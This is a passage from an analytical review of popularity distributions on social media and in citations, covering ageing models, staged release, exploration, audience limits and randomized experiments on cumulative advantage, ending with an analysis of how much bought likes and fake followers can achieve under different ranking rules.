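Ageing removes the source of the power law in the basic model, where the tail consists mostly of old items that have had longer to grow. If every post stops growing after a few days, last month's posts have had no more time than last week's. Garavaglia, van der Hofstad and Woeginger (2017), in *The dynamics of power laws*, studied a model in which an item of age t with k links gains new ones at a rate of

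Y · (ak + b) · g(t),

where Y is its fitness, a and b are constants, and g(t) fades fast enough that its total over an item's lifetime is finite. They proved that when all items are equally fit, the power law ends in an exponential cutoff. Superlinear attachment doesn't restore it, because the model then produces infinitely many links in a finite time. But the power law can return if fitness has no upper limit and very fit items are exponentially rare.

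An earlier model of citations makes the reason easier to see. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, assumed that a paper's chance of another citation is proportional to its fitness, its existing citations and an ageing curve that rises and then declines. If Φ(t) is the fraction of the ageing curve that has passed by age t, the paper has

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ(t)) − 1)

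citations. Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to others, and m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30. Φ eventually reaches 1, so the final count is m(e^λ − 1), or about 52 citations for λ = 1, 192 for λ = 2 and 573 for λ = 3. The speed of ageing doesn't affect this total, so the formula could apply to a post that lasts a day as well as to a paper that lasts for decades.

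If λ is normally distributed across items, e^λ is log-normal, and so is popularity, apart from a shift that hardly affects the tail. If λ is instead exponentially distributed with mean ℓ, the share of items with a final count above x is

P(λ > ln(1 + x/m)) = (1 + x/m)^(−1/ℓ),

which is a power law in the tail with γ = 1 + 1/ℓ. A mean of 0.8, for example, gives a γ of 2.25. Attachment is linear in both cases, so the difference in shape comes entirely from fitness, as it did earlier for items that simply grew at different rates. For engagement ranking to cause the conjectured shift in this model, it would have to change the distribution of λ.

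Attachment still matters, because it magnifies differences in fitness. Without it, a paper would end up with about mλ citations, and exponentially distributed fitness would give only a thin tail. Wang and colleagues tested a model without attachment on physics papers. Its predictions were almost the same as the full model's for papers with fewer than about 8.5 citations in total, but it failed to predict the citations of more highly cited papers. They also found that papers with similar λ from different journals had similar counts after 20 years, even though their early counts differed. However, they estimated λ from the papers' citation histories, so some of this agreement was inevitable.

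The model also implies that γ changes as items age. With exponentially distributed λ, γ at age t is 1 + 1/(ℓΦ(t)). If ℓ is 1, γ is 3 when Φ(t) reaches 1/2 and falls towards 2 as Φ(t) approaches 1. Garavaglia and colleagues found a similar decline in γ in citation data for papers published in a single year.

### How long posts last

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over eleven hours and again after 24. The median tweet got half of its first-day views within 80 minutes. In a larger sample, views per second peaked, on average, 72 seconds after posting. Some tweets' view counts levelled off quickly, while others grew roughly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in age added a similar number of views.

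The conclusion that about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of views after the first day seems too strong, because 34% of tweets gained more than another 10% in views over the next two days. But only 5.5% gained more than 50%.

News videos on YouTube keep attracting views for somewhat longer. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025) collected hourly views for 48,406 videos from prominent channels in 75 countries for *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*. The average video took 7.3 hours to get half of its first-day views. As with the tweets, this half-life ignores views after the first day, so the time to reach half of all views must be longer.

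Studies with longer observation periods find that most posts get nearly all their engagement within days. In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), the median item took about three days to collect 95% of its views. *Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (2025) reports that short videos' likes were stable from about the tenth day.

Videos on early YouTube grew for much longer. In a random sample from *On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity* (2014), the median video took 87% of its observed lifespan to reach 90% of its views. In *Characterizing and Modeling Popularity of User-generated Videos*, Borghol, Mitra and colleagues tracked 29,791 new YouTube videos for eight months from summer 2008. About three-quarters had their most-viewed week within six weeks of upload, while the rest peaked at any time from then until the end of the study.

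A seven-day count now includes nearly all the views most posts will ever get, but in 2008 it would have covered only the start of many videos' growth. Under the ageing model with exponential fitness, γ would be higher in the 2008 counts because those videos were earlier in their growth. A fall in γ between the two periods could therefore come from faster ageing, even if attachment were no stronger.

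Borghol and colleagues also found that a video's early popularity poorly predicted its later popularity. Soon after upload, the correlation between a video's views in one week and the next was only 0.09. This is weak evidence against preferential attachment, because a few very popular videos can dominate such a correlation. However, a video with 1,000 views in one week could get fewer than 100 or more than 10,000 in the next. The tails of the weekly view counts were approximately log-normal.

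### What platforms say about staged release

Instagram gives the clearest description of staged release. According to its *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*, recommendations of reels (short videos) used to depend mainly on how an account's followers engaged with them, so the largest accounts often got the most reach. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes a newer system, now fully launched, for showing reels to people who don't follow the creator. Each reel first goes to a small group of these people who are likely to enjoy it. The best-performing reels then go to a slightly wider group, and the process repeats with the best of those.

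YouTube is less definite about staged release. In *Rene's Top Five on YouTube*, Ritchie (2024), the company's creator liaison, writes that a Short's first hundreds or thousands of views show how people respond, and that a Short that performs worse than others in the feed won't get many more views, though it may take off later. ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* quotes Todd Sherman, who leads Shorts, on finding a "seed audience". Yet according to YouTube's help pages, the system finds videos for each viewer and does not promote videos to an audience. These accounts are compatible if there are no fixed stages and a video appears in more feeds as its predicted engagement rises.

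TikTok's description of its system covers selection, prediction, ranking and a check for similar videos, but not audience stages. The precise stages people cite for Douyin, its Chinese sister app, come from what marketers believe, not from the company. The marketing company KAWO, for example, describes "traffic pools" of 300–500 views, then 1,000–5,000, then more than 10,000. TikTok, at least, does not seem to have guaranteed every video 300 views in 2020, since 37% of the videos Bandy and Diakopoulos collected had 100 views or fewer.

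TikTok (2023) also denies that follower counts or earlier hits directly affect recommendations, but acknowledges that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. Among accounts covering Trump, plays rose with followers to the power 0.73, so ten times the followers meant about five times the plays. Among accounts covering Israel and Palestine, the power was close to zero. In this small, hand-picked sample, any advantage for already popular accounts was weaker than linear preferential attachment requires.

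There is direct evidence that staged release affects the number of hot items, but it comes from shopping. *AliBoost* (2025) describes a system at Alibaba that gives new products exposure in three levels, promoting some and eliminating others. Removing the promotion rule reduced the number of hot items by over 8%, and removing the elimination rule reduced it by over 11%. Using three levels instead of one increased the number of hot items by nearly 9%.

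### A power law from repeated selection

Suppose each stage multiplies a post's audience by b, and a fraction p of posts passes each test. After j successful tests, a post's audience is b^j times its first audience, and a fraction p^j of posts get that far. The share of posts that reach at least x times their first audience is therefore

x^(−ln(1/p) / ln b),

and γ = 1 + ln(1/p)/ln b. With b = 10, the cumulative exponent is 1 if p is 0.1 and 1.3 if p is 0.05, so γ is 2 or 2.3. Each stage uses pb times as much exposure as the one before, so γ is exactly 2 whenever a platform spends the same total exposure on every stage.

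This power law comes from multiplicative growth with random stopping, not from a reward for popularity as such. A post with a million views has the same chance of passing its next test as one with 1,000, but its expected gain is 1,000 times as large. A researcher who measured the attachment function would therefore find linear preferential attachment.

The result depends on the pass rate staying constant, as it would if the platform always promoted the best 10% of posts at each stage. If posts instead had to meet a fixed standard, the pass rate could rise because the surviving posts are better, or fall because wider audiences include people who are less interested. The table compares constant pass rates with one that starts at 20% and halves at each stage, for posts with a first audience of 100.

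| Audience reached | 10% pass each test | 5% pass each test | 20% pass, halving each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.0006% | 0.0025% |

With the halving pass rate, the tail bends like that of a log-normal with σ = ln 10/√(ln 2), or about 2.8, close to the σ of 3 implied by Kuaishou's figures. Staged release can therefore produce either shape, and platforms don't publish the pass rates needed to predict which. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates stages of about 100 and 500 impressions followed by a viral stage, but these numbers are modelling assumptions.

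Luck matters most at the first test. Suppose a post needs 5 likes from its first 100 viewers. A post that 5% of viewers would like has a 56% chance of passing, so two such posts get different results almost half the time. A post that only 2% would like has a 5% chance. If the next test requires 50 likes from 1,000 viewers, the 2% post has almost no chance of passing, but a 5% post still passes only about half the time. Staged release can therefore leave one of two equally appealing posts with a few hundred views while the other reaches 200,000.

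### Exposure reserved for new items

Exploration makes the tail steeper under preferential attachment. Suppose a platform reserves a fraction ε of all views for new items, divides them equally, and distributes the rest by linear preferential attachment. As in the earlier derivation, γ is 1 + 1/(1 − ε). In the long run, the most popular fraction q of items receives a share q^ε of all views. Raising ε from 5% to 20% would raise γ only from 2.05 to 2.25, but it would cut the top 1%'s share from 79% to 40%.

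If the ranker estimates appeal instead, exploration can also create hits by correcting early mistakes. The earlier feed, which dropped posts scoring below 1.5%, lost 19% of the posts that 5% of viewers would like. If it had first shown every post 200 times, it would have dropped only about 0.2% of them at that point.

Live experiments support the idea that exploration helps more items succeed. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) divided users and items into separate groups, so exposure in one group couldn't benefit items in the other. One group's feed reserved slots for new and little-seen items. Over three months, the number of items that passed a given threshold of positive responses after exploration rose at every threshold tested. These thresholds are points on the tail, so comparing the rises could also show whether its shape changed. An equal percentage rise at every threshold would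 leave γ unchanged, while smaller percentage rises at higher thresholds would increase it.

In a month-long experiment reported in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), reserving a slot for fresh content led creators to upload more, and the increase grew as the experiment went on. Users also watched more new content, with a minor effect on short-term engagement.

How much exploration hurts users seems to depend on how well the platform chooses what to explore. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a typical trade-off between user satisfaction and the amount of new content shown. But *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), which tested a method that accounts for the ranker's uncertainty, found that users finished more of the videos they saw. Impressions rose dramatically for little-seen videos and fell modestly for popular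 ones.

Targeting exploration better could bring back some of the concentration it removes. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that allocates early exposure according to how likely it predicts each item is to find an audience. If such a prediction relied on creators' past success, exploration could favour established creators.

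A larger supply of items can also confound these experiments. Pinterest's *PinEqualizer* (2026) avoids this by comparing users who see only older content with users who also see new content, after randomly removing content from the second group's pool so that both groups have the same amount available. Researchers could use the same design to test how new items affect the tail.

However, more exploration doesn't necessarily make popularity match quality. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues simulated users who agree on creators' quality and follow a recommended creator only if that creator is better than those they already follow. They called an outcome fair to the third-best creator, for example, if at most two others had as many followers. When the system recommended creators in proportion to their followers, the worst-treated creator got a fair outcome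 in 57% of runs. Random recommendations raised this only to 58%, because a creator gains nothing from users who have already found someone better. It rose to at least 80% when the system began by recommending every pair of creators in both orders, showing each order to an equal number of users. The benefit was smaller on platforms whose existing data favoured some creators.

### The limit of a finite audience

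Whatever its cause, every popularity tail must end where a platform runs out of viewers. Suppose a post would get x views from an unlimited audience, but the platform has N users. If each view goes to a random user and repeat views don't count, the post reaches about

N(1 − e^(−x/N))

people. The limit costs a post about 5% of its views when x is a tenth of N, and 37% when x equals N. Above that, even a tenfold increase in x adds little, so a power law starts to bend at roughly a tenth of the audience and then falls away sharply. Cha and colleagues proposed the same kind of limit for the most popular videos on early YouTube.

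This limit matters on the largest platforms. TikTok reports more than a billion monthly users. A post that started with 100 viewers and multiplied its audience by ten at each stage would reach a billion people after passing seven tests. If 10% of posts passed each test, one post in 10 million would get that far. Kuaishou received 248 million videos in about two weeks, and at that rate about 25 posts would reach a billion people every two weeks. That is implausible, so a power law with γ = 2 could not extend to the largest audiences.

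The limit applies much earlier to posts that interest only speakers of one language or followers of one hobby. In a community of a million people, the tail would start to bend at about 100,000 views. Combining communities of many sizes would make the overall tail bend gradually, much like that of a log-normal distribution. If the most popular posts reached nearly everyone in their communities, the tail would mostly reflect the sizes of those communities.

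Comparing similar countries of different sizes could help identify why the tail bends. If the cause is a finite audience, the tail in a country with a tenth as many users should bend at about a tenth as many views. If the cause is normally distributed fitness, the bend need not move with the size of the audience.

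## Tests of whether past exposure causes future exposure

Many processes can bend or straighten the tail of the popularity distribution, so its shape can't show whether past exposure causes future exposure. Tracking the same posts over time doesn't settle the question either, because appealing posts tend to be popular both early and late, and researchers can mistake this for an effect of the early views.

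Researchers often make the opposite mistake of treating lasting differences between items as a sign that the items differed from the start. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, show that a process in which past success increases future success can produce any such data, even if all the items started out equal.

Experiments avoid both mistakes by changing early popularity at random. If researchers randomly choose which posts get 50 extra views, the chosen posts and the rest have the same appeal on average, so any later difference between them comes from the extra views or from chance. Researchers can also let several separate audiences choose among the same items and check whether the same items become most popular in each.

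### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts took the second approach in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, a control group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other participants were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, and the researchers measured its appeal by its share of downloads in the control group.

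In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded. Salganik and Watts (2009) give the main figures in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| In the eight worlds | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
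| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Downloads were more unequal in every world than in the control group, whose Gini coefficient in the second experiment was 0.19. Success was also less predictable, since a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the control group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

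Sorting the songs by popularity probably caused most of the extra inequality in the second experiment, but the layout also changed from a grid to a single column, and the share of women among the participants rose from 36% to 74%. If listening fell as a power of rank, the figures in the table would imply a rank exponent s of about 0.3 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. With s at 0.7, a ranking that never changed would give 48 equally appealing songs a Gini of about 0.4. Position alone could therefore explain much of the inequality in the sorted worlds.

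The Gini coefficients stabilized well before the experiments ended. Linear or weaker feedback would produce this pattern, while superlinear feedback would eventually push one song towards a monopoly. But each sorted world had only about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song, so a monopoly may not have had time to emerge. Forty-eight songs are also too few to test for a power-law tail.

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality was similar, but success seemed more predictable. They suspect this was because each participant listened to twice as many songs, so appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If so, luck should matter more on a feed where each user sees only a tiny fraction of the posts.

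### Random early success on real sites

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published experiments in which they gave early success to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites. *success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) quotes most of the results. The petition figures come from a follow-up, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016).

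| Site | Random early success | Average later success without it | Average later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The later totals exclude whatever the experimenters gave. The gaps lasted until the end of each study, though the one for petitions was not statistically significant. On Wikipedia, the fourth site, editors who received a random award later received more awards from other editors. Awards are a poor model for views, however, because an editor, unlike a post, can respond to success by working harder. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, a random award raised Wikipedia editors' median productivity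 by 60%.

Van de Rijt's team also tested whether a larger head start brought a larger advantage. Kickstarter projects got no donation, one donation, or four donations of the same size from different donors. At least one other donor then gave to 32% of the projects that got none, 74% of those that got one, and 87% of those that got four. The difference between one and four donations was not statistically significant.

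These percentages allow a rough estimate of the attachment exponent α. If later donations arrive independently and all projects are equally appealing, the three groups would receive 0.39, 1.35 and 2.04 further donations on average. The first donation multiplied the rate by about 3.5, but going from one donation to four multiplied it by only 1.5, whereas linear attachment would have quadrupled it. This implies an α of about 0.3 above one donation. Projects differ in appeal, which would raise the estimate, but only to about 0.6 if their donation rates followed an exponential distribution.

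The petition follow-up suggests even weaker attachment. Van de Rijt and colleagues posted 400 petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures from volunteers. The petitions then drew an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 further signatures, respectively, excluding strangers who signed more than one petition. A nearly twelvefold increase in initial signatures therefore raised later ones by about 70%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.2. At this rate, about 150 extra initial signatures would bring in one more later signature.

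However, the petitions had too few signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured how people respond to a visible count that doesn't affect exposure. A feed that shows popular posts to more people could produce much stronger feedback, as the sorted worlds in Music Lab did.

### Twitter's account recommendations

The closest known case of a recommender producing linear attachment is Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which suggests accounts. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, studied its rollout to all users, which began on 30 July 2010 and took about a week. Users created an average of 7.7 million new follow links a day in the four weeks before the rollout and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after it.

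Accounts of every size gained new followers faster than before, but the increase was about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with at least 100,000. The share of new links going to the smaller group fell from 75% to 71%.

Twitter mostly recommended friends of friends, meaning accounts followed by the people a user already follows. Su and colleagues analysed a simple version of this rule. It picks a random account that the user follows, then a random account that this first account follows. They proved that in a random network with E follow links, the chance of recommending an account with k followers is almost exactly

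k / E.

An account with 10,000 followers therefore gets ten times as many recommendations as one with 1,000, even though the rule doesn't use follower counts. Popular accounts are recommended more often because more paths lead to them, as in Redner's description of authors finding papers through reference lists.

Real recommendations came fairly close to this prediction. In data from one week in October 2015, the number of recommendations per follower varied by no more than a factor of two across accounts ranging from fewer than ten followers to more than 10 million. The most popular accounts got somewhat fewer per follower than smaller ones, probably because Twitter had adjusted the rule to make its suggestions more diverse.

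Recommending accounts in proportion to their followers favoured popular accounts because these had been growing more slowly in percentage terms. Before Twitter launched its recommendations, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day, while those with more than a million grew by about 0.1%. Proportional recommendations add the same percentage to both. If they add 0.05 percentage points a day, the smaller accounts grow 17% faster and the larger ones 50% faster, close to what Su and colleagues observed. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to follow the most popular accounts when Twitter recommended them. New followers from recommendations may therefore have risen more than proportionally with follower count, even though exposure did not.

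Judging by the citation data, a change like this could turn a log-normal into a power law. But the recommender seems to have moved Twitter only partway to linear attachment. After the launch, the most popular accounts still had the lowest percentage growth. In the example above, α between accounts with a few hundred followers and those with a few million rises only from about 0.88 to 0.91. At that pace, an account would need hundreds of millions of followers before recommendations brought it as many new followers as ordinary growth did.

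This evidence is also a limited guide to engagement-ranked feeds because it concerns followers, which accounts can accumulate for years, whereas most posts stop spreading within days. The linear exposure comes from counting paths through a network, and a ranker that predicts engagement need not produce it. Su and colleagues compared Twitter before and after the launch without a control group, and they did not test whether the tail of the follower distribution changed shape. They do cite an earlier experiment on IBM's internal social network, in which separate groups of about 600 people each got recommendations from a different algorithm, and the friend-of-friend rule again favoured people who were already popular.

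### Identical posts on Bluesky

Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, studied feeds of posts on Bluesky, where anyone can build a custom feed that other users can subscribe to. They recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 of these feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They then looked for posts by different authors that had exactly the same text and were posted no more than two hours apart. They found 64,853 sets of identical posts across 250 feeds. Most were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

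In 33% of the sets, one copy appeared in the feed's top 50 while another was missing. Wang and Singhal measured exposure as 1/R for a post at rank R and as zero for a missing post. By this measure, copies from new authors, whose posts had not previously appeared in that feed, got 0.061 less exposure, about the difference between ranks 8 and 16. When a new author competed with one the feed had shown before, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the new author had more followers, their copy ranked lower in 74% of 746 comparisons.

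This looks like a rich-get-richer effect among authors within each feed, but it could also arise if some feeds admit only authors on a list. In those feeds, an unlisted author would always count as new and never appear, whatever the feed had shown before. Wang and Singhal could not see how most of the feeds worked, and they report no test that separates such lists from other rules. The estimate stayed negative when they left out any one feed, but that doesn't rule out this explanation if many feeds use lists.

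Two results suggest that lists are not the whole explanation. First, new authors sometimes ranked higher, so at least some feeds were open to them, unless these were listed authors who had not appeared since the recording began. Second, among all authors, those with more past exposure in a feed also tended to have more current exposure, which would not happen if a list only determined which authors could appear. However, the second result was no longer significant at the 5% level after Wang and Singhal corrected for all the tests they ran.

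Two posts with identical text can also differ in appeal. People may trust a headline more from a newspaper's main account than from an unknown one, and that trust may be why a feed showed the newspaper's posts before. The study rules out differences in wording, but because nobody assigned the accounts' histories at random, it can't show that past exposure caused the gap.

### Random changes to ranked feeds

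Few published experiments have randomly changed exposure in a ranked feed and then tracked the ranker's later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses one such experiment, run in 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week, the platform raised the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and ended for each user once such a video had appeared in their feed. About 18% of these users received one, compared with 2% of the control group.

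The campaign backfired, and users in the boosted group spent 15% more time on the app at night that week. Their night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Celebrity entertainment's share of their recommended videos was also 1.5% higher than in the control group during the campaign and 0.6% higher over the next eight weeks. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranker had been showing some users too little of this content to learn that they liked it, and that their responses to the reminders corrected this.

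That explanation is plausible, but gaming videos gained nearly 4%, more than celebrity videos did. The boosted group also spent more time on the app late at night, when people may want different videos. The platform's ranker takes the time of day into account, so part of the change in their feeds could reflect when they were watching.

The lasting effect on celebrity videos was also small. The average user's feed contained about 400 videos a day, 2% of them celebrity entertainment, so a 0.6% rise is about one extra celebrity video every three weeks. The increase in celebrity videos and the extra night use both shrank after the boost ended, whereas compounding would have made them grow. The experiment compared users rather than videos, so it can't show whether the boosted videos became more popular. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found in a simulation that a product's lead in likes kept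 widening after a brief boost, but that result depends on how the simulated users behave.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, whose recommendations featured more titles from a chosen category for five weeks. The researchers used the experiment to check their model of how recommendations affect what people watch. Testing for cumulative advantage would also require measuring whether the extra viewing led Netflix to recommend those titles more afterwards.

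Ordinary platform experiments are poorly suited to this question because they split users but not posts. If a post gains likes from one group, the ranker may also show it more often to the other group, which hides the effect. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), a study of the short-video app Kwai, describes the same problem for creators and solves it by assigning separate sets of creators to the two groups. A test of preferential attachment would need separate sets of posts, with random boosts of several sizes. If later exposure rose in proportion to a post's total views, including the boost, attachment would be linear.

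Some platforms already give new items extra exposure, but not in a way that shows whether past exposure causes future exposure. The system in *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) guarantees each item a minimum amount of exposure. On average, the guarantee supplied only about 40% of that minimum, and the main recommender supplied the rest. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* suggests that the early exposure helps items gain further exposure, but the 40% figure alone doesn't show how much exposure the main recommender would have given the same items without that early exposure.

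Comparing ranked and chronological feeds doesn't isolate the effect of past exposure. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for the same Twitter users, recorded at the same time in February 2023. Exposure was more concentrated on one account in the ranked feed, scoring 0.46 on a measure of this concentration, compared with 0.24 in the chronological feed. Nearly all of the difference came from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, whose tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The second most widely shown account reached slightly fewer people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

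### What bought engagement can achieve

If early popularity brings later popularity, people can profit by faking early popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* tested the effect of false popularity in a music market with 12,207 participants by reversing the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. The experiment also reversed an entire ranking, which is far more than someone buying likes for one post could do.

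The Kickstarter experiment suggests that buyers benefit most from the first few units. The petition experiment suggests that a higher count has little effect where it doesn't change exposure.

On an engagement-ranked feed, the benefit of bought likes depends on how quickly the ranker corrects its estimate. Suppose a post that 2% of viewers would like gets 50 bought likes from 50 showings. Under the earlier smoothing formula, (k + 2)/(n + 100), its score jumps to 35%. The score stays above 5% for about the first 1,500 genuine showings, during which the post outranks established posts with like rates of up to 5%. After 10,000 showings, its score is down to 2.5%. The purchase might carry the post through the first test of a staged release, but a later test would probably stop it. Under linear preferential attachment, 50 bought likes would make a post that already had 5 likes grow 11 times as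 fast, and the ranker would never correct this advantage.

Bought likes can also send a post to the wrong people. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a system at Meta that first shows a new video to the creator's social connections, then looks for users similar to those who engaged with it. If the early likes come from fake accounts, the system will look for users who resemble them. Those users may have little interest in the video, and their weak response would lower its score.

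Fake followers would have even less effect under Twitter's friend-of-friend rule. A fake follower that nobody follows creates no path from a real user to the account that bought it, so even a thousand would bring no extra recommendations.

It seems harder to sabotage a comment with a single vote than to promote one. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarizes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit. A random initial up-vote made later up-votes more likely. An initial down-vote made later down-votes more likely, but it also attracted enough extra up-votes to offset the effect.
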